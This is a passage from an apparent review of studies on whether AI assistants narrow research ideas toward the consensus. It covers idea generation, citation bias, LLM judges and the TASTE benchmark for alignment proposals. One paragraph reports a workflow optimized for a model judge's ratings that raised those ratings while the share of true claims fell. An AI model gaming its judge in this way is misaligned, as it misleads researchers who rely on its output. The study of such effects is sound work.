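| Bridge opportunity, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Bridge opportunity, machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Bridge opportunity, *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Synthesis, machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| Synthesis, *Nature Communications* | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

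The same pattern appeared in the verbs that best described the ideas of two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34 percent of their ideas and 2 percent of the human ones. The human ideas often changed one specific part of an existing method, and "replace" was the main verb for 9 percent of them, compared with 1 percent of the models' ideas.

This is the clearest evidence of homogenization among these experiments, because people and models worked from comparable sources and the gap between them is large. But it doesn't fit the idea that assistants exaggerate whatever is already most common. With seven possible reasons, the average share is 14.3 percent. Bridge opportunities made up only 12.1 percent of the human papers, so at least one other reason was more common. With $\gamma$ above 1, bridges should have become even less common relative to that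 reason. Instead, they made up about half of the ideas from both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more than any other reason. Comparing bridges with the most common human reason would give a negative $\gamma$ for these models. Both seem biased toward a type of idea that most published papers don't contain, much as the chat version of Llama 2 praised books whatever most readers thought of them.

The two tendencies could still occur together, since an assistant can combine popular concepts. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overused certain technical concepts, including multi-omics integration (combining several kinds of biological data) and diffusion policies (a method for controlling robots). Of 317 mentions of multi-omics integration, 95 percent were in the models' ideas, although the models supplied only two thirds of the ideas. The 11,683 human papers contained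 about 16 mentions, so the concept was not especially common there. It might be more popular in the wider literature, or the models might overuse it regardless of its popularity. Chen and colleagues didn't check how common the overused concepts were across each field.

The task itself may encourage models to combine work from different papers, because it presents six papers as if they belong together and the original prompt included an instruction to synthesize a research gap from them. When Chen and colleagues used more neutral wording, the share of bridge opportunities fell from 50 to 45 percent for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This does not fully test the explanation, because the neutral prompt still required one coherent idea based only on the papers provided.

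The human ideas also went through an extra step. A model extracted them from finished papers by looking for each paper's innovation and its departure from earlier work, which could make a human idea that was a combination look less like one. The labels may also be unreliable. Two of the study's authors checked 150 of them and mostly agreed, but they could see the model's choices, which may have influenced them. But many labels would have to be wrong to turn a small difference into a fourfold one.

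A researcher reading a single proposal probably wouldn't notice any of this. GPT-5.4-mini also scored the ideas for how precisely they identified a problem and how generic they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human papers on both measures, but the model still favored bridge opportunities far more than people did.

### Whether reasoning widens the range

The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes ideas more varied. In the experiment by Bao and colleagues, reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses. But when Chen and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B, bridge opportunities rose from 50 to 71 percent of its ideas and synthesis from 39 to 52 percent. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bridge opportunities rose from 52 to 59 percent and synthesis from 23 to 31 percent.

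Both results can be right, because the two studies measured different things. If a model proposes combining interpretability with game theory and then with neuroscience, the embeddings of the two ideas may be far apart, but both ideas are bridges between fields. More reasoning could lead a model to choose more distant topics while it keeps combining them in the same way.

The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate the effect of reasoning. Chen and colleagues ran the cleaner test by turning reasoning on and off within the same model, but they did this for only two models. Bao and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, which may also have differed in other ways, such as their training data. Four of their five reasoning models came from OpenAI. Neither result shows whether reasoning makes an assistant more willing to recommend an unpopular agenda.

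### Published papers as a comparison

All three studies compare assistants' untested ideas with people's finished papers. Researchers also have ideas that they soon drop, that fail in the lab or that reviewers reject. If 40 percent of researchers' first ideas were simple combinations of existing methods, but most of those never became papers, the published record would greatly understate how often researchers think of combinations. This problem is most serious for the comparison of research taste, which used papers from selective conferences and a selective journal.

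*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's research ideas with people's. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, but somewhat less feasible. However, when the model generated thousands of ideas on a topic, most were duplicates.

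The two findings are compatible. A reviewer who sees a proposal once may find it original, with no way of knowing that the assistant has suggested the same idea to many other people. So high novelty ratings for individual ideas don't rule out homogenization across a field. The duplicates don't establish conformity to consensus either.

### What a small set of papers leaves out

An assistant that receives five interpretability papers will almost certainly propose an interpretability project. In the experiments that gave the assistant a set of papers or a prepared puzzle, the researchers had already chosen the topic, so the assistant never faced Ruth and Daniel's question. These experiments can show how far an assistant moves from the starting point it was given, but not which starting point it would have chosen.

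Staying close to the sources might even help an unpopular agenda. If Daniel supplies five papers on scalable oversight and the assistant develops them faithfully, he gets a scalable oversight project even if most of the field prefers interpretability. An assistant that conformed to consensus would drift from his papers towards the majority's methods or questions. An experimenter could test for this by giving assistants three papers from each of two agendas, matched for quality, and recording which agenda the new idea continues. Repeating the test with many pairs of agendas that differ in popularity would show whether assistants tend to continue the more popular one.

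Giving the models more detail about the same papers doesn't seem to help. When Chen and colleagues replaced the abstracts with summaries that the models wrote after reading the full papers, the number of bridge opportunities in a sample of 1,000 rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models still had only about six papers each, while a human author draws on years of reading, failed experiments and conversations with colleagues.

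Embeddings have a related limitation, because they mostly capture a text's topic. A project to show that interpretability can detect deception and a project to show that it can't would probably have very similar embeddings, although only one of them challenges the popular view. Two conventional interpretability projects on different kinds of model might be further apart. Either breadth or disagreement can therefore increase with little or no change in the other. Similarly, Bao and colleagues needed a separate classifier to find null hypotheses because "A affects B" and "A does not affect B" share nearly all their words.

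### Larger models and longer projects

Most of the ideas in these experiments came from models much less capable than the current best. The four open models that Tang and Yang used have between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and some of the models that Bao and colleagues tested date from 2024. A weak model might propose an obvious combination because it can't produce a better idea. If so, the narrowing could disappear as models improve.

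So far, there is little evidence that size alone solves the problem. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families. In every family, the larger model's reasons for doing a study were further from the human pattern than the smaller model's. Capability may matter in other ways, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human pattern. Even for those two, about 35 percent of the ideas would have needed a different reason to match the human distribution.

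GPT-5.4 was the strongest model that Tang and Yang tested, and its ideas were the most tightly clustered. They also resembled highly cited papers more than any other model's ideas did. That resemblance could reflect greater conformity, but it could equally reflect better judgment about which problems matter. Tang and Yang tested GPT-5.4 only on papers from 2022, so it may also have learned in training which lines of work later succeeded.

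The frameworks in these studies only produced proposals, whereas a researcher with more time would test ideas and change direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents ran experiments over hundreds of hours of GPU time. The agents produced minor findings that interested the researchers who wrote the original papers, but they didn't substantively answer the research questions and committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

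The researchers had noticed this problem in trial runs, so they barred the agents from starting to write up their work for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. Two cases can't establish how common the problem is, and an agent can settle too early on an obscure approach as well as on a popular one. But if an assistant's first idea tends to be its most typical one, settling early makes the assistant more likely to pursue that idea.

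## Experiments on which papers assistants cite and how they rate ideas

Before Daniel chooses a project, he might ask an assistant what to read, and once he has several ideas he might ask it to rank them. Experimenters can study both tasks by comparing an assistant's references with a paper's real bibliography, and its ratings with those of experts.

### References from memory

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to supply references for 10,000 journal articles published between 1999 and 2021. Their earlier paper, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), studied the references models suggest for passages within a paper. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o saw each article's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and had to suggest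 as many references as the article contained. It had no search tool, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

About 43 percent of GPT-4o's roughly 275,000 references matched a real publication. Of those, about 90 percent were among the most-cited tenth of papers from their field and year, and more than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the share in the human bibliographies. GPT-4o's references had higher median citation counts than the human ones in every field.

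This is amplification of papers instead of views, but it could come from memorization rather than a preference for famous papers. A famous paper's title appears in thousands of bibliographies, so a model can reproduce it exactly. The model may have memorized an obscure paper's title only partly and produce one that matches no real paper. Discarding the invented references then leaves mostly references to famous papers.

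To test for this, Algaba and colleagues compared each article's surviving references with an equal number of the most-cited papers in its real bibliography. GPT-4o's references still had more citations, so invented references don't explain the whole gap. However, GPT-4o may have named famous papers because it couldn't recall any others.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models also favored highly cited papers. The median citation count of their real references ranged from 359 to 1,132, while the typical paper in the four fields had between 50 and 100. People's bibliographies also favor well-cited papers, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. The two models that invented the most references had the lowest medians. If the bias came mainly from discarding invented references, those two should have had the highest. Models may avoid inventing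 references by sticking to famous papers, in which case training them to be more accurate could make the bias worse.

An assistant that prefers famous papers doesn't necessarily prefer the majority agenda. If Daniel asks for references on scalable oversight, he may just get that agenda's best-known papers. What an assistant writes about the papers also matters, and *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested this with 1,746 papers on natural language processing. The experimenters hid the citations in more than 63,000 passages, and six models wrote replacement sentences with their own citations.

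The models criticized the work they cited less often than the human authors had, and they favored older and more popular papers. This preference was stronger in contrasting citations, where people more often cite recent, little-known work. If Daniel's draft disputes a claim from a recent, little-read interpretability paper, an assistant completing the draft might instead cite a famous older paper approvingly.

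However, the models cited authors further from the writer's own circle of collaborators than people did, and GPT-4o's references in the earlier experiment included fewer self-citations than the real bibliographies. An assistant can therefore introduce Daniel to work from outside his circle while still steering him towards authors who are already widely read.

### What search changes

An assistant that can search can cite a paper without remembering its title, so search should remove the part of the lean that comes from memory. But search could also introduce a new lean when the search tool ranks the papers or when the assistant chooses among them.

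Ai2 Asta, a research tool from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, runs a keyword search and a search by meaning, collects up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and keeps the 50 passages that best match the question. The ranking doesn't directly use citation counts. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, gave Asta ten questions about the study of science, then asked them again four days later. It retrieved almost the same amount of material each time, but the papers it cited changed noticeably. The cited papers also didn't correspond to the retrieved ones, which suggests a further, hidden selection step.

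Ai2's public data cover about 113,000 Asta queries, with roughly 4 million citations to around 2 million publications. That averages about two citations per publication, so Asta cites far more than a small canon, although it could still cite some papers thousands of times.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) describes a different system that also follows the bibliographies of the papers it finds. This probably favors well-cited work, since a paper cited by fifty others can be found through any of them. But the system then ranks the papers by relevance, which could favor obscure work. When a separate model rated the results for 250 computer science papers, it rated 51 percent of the references chosen by humans as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of those chosen by the two best versions of the system.

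People often cite general-purpose work, such as the papers that introduced the Transformer architecture and the Adam training algorithm. These papers are among the most famous in the field, but their abstracts have little to do with any particular project, so a ranking based strictly on relevance may include fewer of them than people do. People were also about 2.5 times as likely as the best versions to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. Human bibliographies are therefore a flawed standard. The judge's verdict is also flawed, because the judge and the ranking system both compared a paper's full text with each candidate's title and abstract, which made them somewhat more likely to agree.

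Even when assistants can search, their short reading lists omit most of the papers experts would include. *TaxoBench* (2026) found that the best of seven research agents retrieved 21 percent of the papers that experts cited. Newer agents reached 25 percent, mainly by listing more papers. In the study by Sahu and colleagues, the best system found 22 percent with its top 100 suggestions, and the systems needed about 10,000 candidates to pass 80 percent, so ranking strongly affects which papers make a short list.

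There is some evidence that AI search widens what researchers cite. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), users' reading became more diverse after Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search tool, in February 2023. Researchers who adopted language models cited documents that were 0.38 years younger on average, and they didn't cite well-known work more often. But these researchers chose their own references from what they found, and early adopters may already have had different reading habits.

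These results suggest that search reduces the bias towards famous papers, but they don't show by how much. Measuring the reduction would require repeating the experiment on 10,000 articles using the same model with and without search. The reduction would also depend on the search tool, because a tool that sorted results by citation count would restore the bias regardless of what the model remembered.

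### What scientists like in an idea

In the ratings half of their study, Bao and colleagues sent the models' hypotheses to the scientists whose preprints had supplied the puzzles. Each scientist received five hypotheses about their own puzzle, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The scientists rated how novel and feasible each hypothesis was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

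The scientists preferred hypotheses like their own. With the three quality ratings held constant, an increase of 0.1 in similarity (where 1 is identical) raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis by about 0.13 points on the rating scale, roughly as much as an extra point for novelty did. They also considered similar hypotheses more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel.

Some of this preference is reasonable. The scientists knew how their own hypotheses had turned out, so an idea's resemblance to a successful one was evidence in its favor. The quality ratings should capture most of that evidence, but a single number for probability is only a rough summary of what someone knows, and similarity may reflect some of what the ratings missed.

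Averaging ratings can turn people's preference for their own kind of idea into a preference for the majority's. Suppose 60 interpretability researchers each give an interpretability project 7 out of 9 and an equally good scalable oversight project 5, while 40 scalable oversight researchers do the reverse. The interpretability project averages 6.2 and the scalable oversight project 5.8 because there are more interpretability researchers, even though no individual deferred to the majority.

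The scientists also cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than about whether it was new. Each extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility. A judge trained on their willingness to adopt ideas would also learn to give probability more weight than novelty.

### Scores in the upper middle

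Bao and colleagues gave the same rubric to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Even a perfect judge would fall well short of a correlation of 1, because experts disagree. The models are also older than the best current ones.

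Their scores clustered in the upper middle of the 9-point scale. Explicitly encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

Bunched scores can hide an unusual idea even if the judge isn't biased against it. Suppose a lab has ten proposals and can fund one. Experts would give the one unusual proposal a 9 and the nine conventional ones a 6, but the judge gives all ten a 7. If the lab breaks the tie at random, the unusual proposal has a 10 percent chance of being funded, while the experts would have chosen it every time. If an assistant produces mostly conventional ideas, the ideas selected using such a judge will tend to be conventional too, simply because there are more of them.

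Uncertainty can have a similar effect. A judge that thinks an idea is equally likely to deserve a 9 or a 3 might reasonably average the two and give it a 6, the same score it would give an idea that is clearly mediocre. The uncertain idea might then rank below a routine one that clearly deserves a 7, even though the chance of a 9 could justify a small test.

Scores bunched between 6 and 7 could still correlate highly with the experts' scores if they kept the same order. That order is lost when the judge gives different ideas the same score. When Bao and colleagues converted the scores into choices between pairs of hypotheses, Gemini matched the scientists' novelty preferences only 30 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, apparently because it so often gave both hypotheses similar scores.

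Asking the models to compare two hypotheses directly raised agreement on novelty to 53 percent for Gemini and from 43 to 61 percent for o4-mini Deep Research. Conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61 percent of the time. But the models' answers changed when the hypotheses swapped places or the question was reworded, so some of the improvement may not reflect judgment. Daniel would still do better to ask for comparisons, in both orders, than for marks out of nine.

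### Judges that learn a field's preferences

Developers can also train a judge on experts' choices. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter open model, Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a reward $r$ for each quality. The probability that a scientist rates hypothesis $a$ above hypothesis $b$ is then

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the scientists' ratings, with more weight on large differences. On new pairs, the biology version matched the scientists 69 percent of the time on novelty, 62 percent on feasibility and 67 percent on probability. The social science version scored 64, 62 and 67 percent on the same three measures. The best existing reward models performed close to chance.

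This training treats whatever the raters preferred as the correct answer. If 60 percent of them rate an interpretability project above a scalable oversight project, the formula fits a reward difference of about 0.4. That difference represents the split accurately, but a judge that has to pick a winner will choose interpretability every time. An idea generator trained on this judge's choices will have no incentive to propose scalable oversight.

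Two features of the reward model from Bao and colleagues could weaken this effect. The model receives the scientist's own ideas alongside the hypotheses, so it can learn a particular person's preferences and might rate the same project differently for Ruth and Daniel. That brings it closer to user sycophancy. The model also scores novelty and probability separately, so a user who wants riskier ideas can give novelty more weight than most scientists do.

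Citations provide far more training data than surveys. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and was rewarded for choosing the more-cited paper. In testing, the model's answer counted as correct only if it chose the more-cited paper both times when the pair was shown in each order.

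| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the main test without this training, so a general-purpose assistant can predict quite well what a field will cite, whether or not it uses that knowledge when giving advice.

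A paper's citations depend partly on how many people work in its area. Suppose an interpretability paper and a scalable oversight paper are equally good, but twice as many researchers later write about interpretability. The interpretability paper will probably get more citations, and a judge trained on the pair will learn to rate it higher. Matching papers by field doesn't prevent this if both areas fall into the same category, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse.

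In one of their examples, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm would get more citations than a paper on synthetic training data. Its reasoning included practical relevance, but also "citation momentum". It makes sense to consider momentum when predicting citations, but it would be a poor reason for Daniel to choose a project.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. For each starting paper, the generator wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas to those of the original model 81.5 percent of the time.

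Most of that improvement may not have come from citations, because a generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge won 73 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the panel's verdict shows only that other models rated them more promising. If the panel shares the judge's preferences, the generator could win just as often by merely learning to propose popular ideas.

### Skill or shared preference

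Good papers tend to attract citations, so a judge that predicts citations may have learned to recognize good work. The physics result supports this, because knowing which computer science topics are fashionable shouldn't help much in physics. The gains also persisted, at 8 to 12 percentage points, in two sets of more closely matched pairs, one linked to the same faculty member and the other matched by topic. The judge must have learned something besides famous names and popular topics, though it could have learned to recognize well-written abstracts and broad claims.

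The high accuracy on review scores is weaker support because reviewers belong to the same community as the people who cite papers, and both groups may share its preferences. Separating a judge's skill from shared preference requires testing the judge on a target that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict experimental results. They collected pairs of AI methods that a published paper had tested on the same benchmarks, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the correct answer. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarizing earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it chose the winner 77 percent of the time, up from about 52 percent before training.

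They also asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to predict the results for 45 pairs, with five researchers on each. The majority was right for 48.9 percent of the pairs and the system for 64.4 percent. The difference is only seven pairs, so it doesn't firmly establish that the system is better, but the results do suggest that expert opinion was a poor guide to which method would work.

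The researchers sided with the majority of their group 75.1 percent of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so about 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers therefore had little consensus, and a judge trained on their predictions would probably have learned very little about which methods work.

The system also seemed to resist some signs of prestige, since its accuracy held up when Wen and colleagues added the names of famous labs to the descriptions of losing ideas. However, an untrained version favored older ideas when it read only the abstracts of the papers it found, and its accuracy fell from 42 to 39 percent on a sample of 600 pairs. Summaries of the full papers reduced this bias and raised accuracy to 53 percent. Superficial reading could therefore make an assistant with search more conformist, separately from any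 preferences it learned in training.

Published comparisons can be selective, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, each compared with an existing method. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

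Later work also finds that models judge research ideas better when they learn from past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on benchmark leaderboards, and these models matched or beat much larger ones at comparing ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that knowledge from earlier experiments made models better at ranking untried changes in the same setting. This knowledge could help more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning.

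Relying on a model's opinion instead can favor false claims. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had models make claims about machine-learning settings that already had complete tables of results, so every claim could be checked. They then optimized the instructions and workflow around the models to raise another model's ratings of the claims' novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models that made claims, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46 to 68 percent. The judge was rewarding apparent novelty rather than conformity, which shows that overvaluing novelty can be as misleading as overvaluing popularity, though the result came from a single optimized workflow.

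An experimenter could test the two accounts of Scientific Judge by running it on the pairs from Wen and colleagues and looking separately at those where the less-cited method worked better. A judge that had learned only popularity would usually get those pairs wrong.

Even a judge trained entirely on results would help Daniel with only part of his decision. It could compare two ways of helping a reviewer find flaws in AI-written code, because both can be run on the same programs. Interpretability and scalable oversight have no common benchmark, and researchers would have to agree on what success means before anyone could build one.

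## Experiments with AI judges and AI researchers in alignment

Alignment has no common benchmark for research agendas, so experimenters have tried two other approaches. One group compared AI models' choices between research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Others gave AI agents narrow alignment problems with numerical scores and recorded which methods the agents tried. Knowing what most alignment researchers work on helps in judging whether a model in these experiments is following the majority.

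### Where alignment effort goes

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links, mostly papers and posts from the year to November 2025, into about 70 agendas. Its staffing figures are rough guesses with wide ranges. The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding the figures up would count some people more than once.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed |
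|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find failures | 100 or more | 57 |
| Reverse engineering models' internal workings | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, a branch of interpretability | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control (safeguards that should work even on a misaligned AI) | 5–50 | 22 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Using AI to supervise AI systems that improve other AI | 1–10 | 8 |

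The largest group by headcount works on adjusting models until their outputs look right, and it belongs to neither side of Ruth and Daniel's question. The review guesses that this group has more than 500 people, mostly in companies' post-training teams.

Interpretability has far more publications than scalable oversight. The review's interpretability section has about 200 entries, including some repeats. Scalable oversight has no section of its own, and the closest match, on using AI to supervise or explain other AI, has 25 entries, a ratio of about eight to one. If control, the monitoring of written reasoning and a further group of AI-assisted methods also count as oversight, the total rises to 76 and the ratio falls below three to one.

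This choice of categories would affect any measurement of amplification. If an assistant recommended interpretability eight times as often as scalable oversight, the estimate of $\gamma$ would be about 1 (no amplification) with the narrow count and about 2.1 with the broad count.

An research agenda can also keep a large literature after some experts lose enthusiasm for it. Sparse coding, which tries to split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can name, has 44 entries in the review, which describes its funders as roughly everyone. The critiques listed beside it include a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which got negative results with the agenda's main tool and made that work a lower priority. An assistant that judged research agendas by their number of papers would keep recommending sparse coding while a prominent group was moving away from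 it.

### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

For *TASTE*, a benchmark from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models prefer the same alignment proposals as experienced researchers do. They started with 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. The proposals came from three established agendas: scalable oversight, control and model organisms. (In model organisms research, people deliberately build a model with a particular flaw so that they can study it.)

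Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these proposals to questions that might have prompted them, such as why a defense that does well on benchmarks still fails against new attacks. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. A model-based grader cut the 80 to 20, and another agent picked three, favoring those that resembled one of the 93 originals. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better but less novel. The final 135 proposals, on 45 questions, had all passed a filter for similarity to existing work.

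Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with that of the pair the researcher had not talked to.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
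|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The first figure is barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, and confidence improved it only a little. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that researchers still held strongly after discussion, and the last figure is based on fewer than 20 pairs.

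The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the answer key is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the key about 77 percent of the time.

The filtering makes sense because a benchmark needs questions with reasonably stable answers, but it means the 77 percent figure is for unusually clear cases. In the unfiltered first round, the researchers had almost no shared preference for an assistant to conform to.

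Baig and colleagues also used a model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In about 17 percent, someone had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but a field may benefit from keeping some of the other disagreements, since they lead people to different projects.

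### What the scores measure

A high score on TASTE would partly measure conformity. Nobody carried out the projects, so the answer key records what researchers liked rather than what worked. The instructions asked them for preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would agree with. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers (one supplied 38), so a model with a perfect score would have learned, at least in part, to agree with three people about projects in three established agendas.

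No model came close to that. The 19 models scored between 41 and 60 percent, and guessing would give 50. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60 percent, followed by Kimi K3 with 59. The newest of the 19 came out in July 2026, so later models may do better.

Even Fable 5's score could be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60 percent about half the time. The better evidence of real ability is that Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent as Baig and colleagues raised its reasoning effort. It made a similar gain, from 46 to 58 percent, when it scored the proposals one at a time.

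These scores come from asking each model to predict how a particular researcher had rated the proposals, which is closer to guessing a user's opinion than to giving advice. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgment, the range was almost the same, from 41 to 62 percent, although some models' scores changed a lot. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent when it predicted a researcher's ratings and 62 percent when it gave its own view.

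The low scores count against the idea that models simply reproduce these experts' taste, and so does a further comparison. On 63 pairs, most of the held-out ratings agreed with the answer key, and on 16 pairs most disagreed. A model that followed the majority of researchers should match the key on most of the 63 pairs and few of the 16. Fable 5 matched it on 64 percent of the 63 pairs and 56 percent of the 16, and Kimi K3 on 57 and 56 percent. But with only 16 pairs in the second group, this test could easily miss a moderate tendency to follow the majority.

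A model can conform to the literature without sharing the taste of experienced researchers. The rating scale was built on this distinction, since a score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model. Most of the pairs also compared projects within a few established agendas, so a model could choose between the projects no better than chance and still recommend interpretability to every newcomer.

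### The question, importance and novelty

A model can score near 50 percent because its choices are noisy or because it has consistent preferences that differ from the researchers', and there is evidence of both. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models most sensitive to order tended to score worse.

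But the models' choices also followed a pattern. Baig and colleagues separately asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. They compared those answers with the models' and the researchers' preferences.

| Quality, as judged by the model | Correlation with the model's preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
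|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models usually chose the proposal they rated as more important, but these ratings were poor predictors of which proposal the researchers preferred. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel, though novelty had almost no effect on the models' own choices.

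The models could apparently recognize a quality that experts valued but didn't use it. If both measures were binary, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that always picking the more novel proposal matched the researchers about 70 percent of the time. That would beat every model's score on the full benchmark, although anyone using this rule would have chosen it after seeing the answers.

Of the results in TASTE, this one looks most like consensus conformity, but a model can ignore novelty without preferring familiar work. A preference for familiar work would produce a clearly negative correlation between novelty and the model's choice, and only Opus 5 had anything like that, at −0.22. The researchers may also have valued novelty more than usual, because they had just read many proposals that resembled existing ones and had been instructed to penalize ideas that added nothing to well-known public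 papers.

The question in the prompt also biased the models. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. When that question was shown, the five leading models matched the answer key only 29 percent of the time on average, well below chance. Under the rubric, the models were supposed to judge the content of the proposals. But 42 percent of their explanations for these pairs relied mainly on how well each proposal answered the question, compared with 5 percent for pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

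When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the five models' average score rose to 47 percent. Removing the bias therefore only brought them up to about chance level. Other researchers agreed with the answer key on the same pairs 82 percent of the time.

This bias is more like user sycophancy than consensus conformity, because it depends on what the person asked for. If Daniel asks how to make interpretability tools more reliable, an assistant with this bias will favor the proposal that does this most directly, even if a better project would test whether the tools help reviewers at all. The majority view can still influence the assistant this way, since researchers often phrase their questions in a popular agenda's terms. Daniel could ask the assistant to compare the proposals in a new conversation, without telling it the original question.

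Models can also learn these researchers' preferences from examples. With past ratings in the prompt, Kimi K3's score rose from 59 to 66 percent, while Opus 5's fell from 51 to 41. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written control proposals, chosen from 40, in the first selection round for the fellowship. The people choosing the projects did not know that AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

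### Rating arguments when the conclusion is in dispute

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that experiments can't settle. It relies on the fact that experts can agree about whether an argument is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. Its main dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has 560 short texts that take a position on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against those positions.

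A model rates the arguments using a detailed rubric. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score as 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85.

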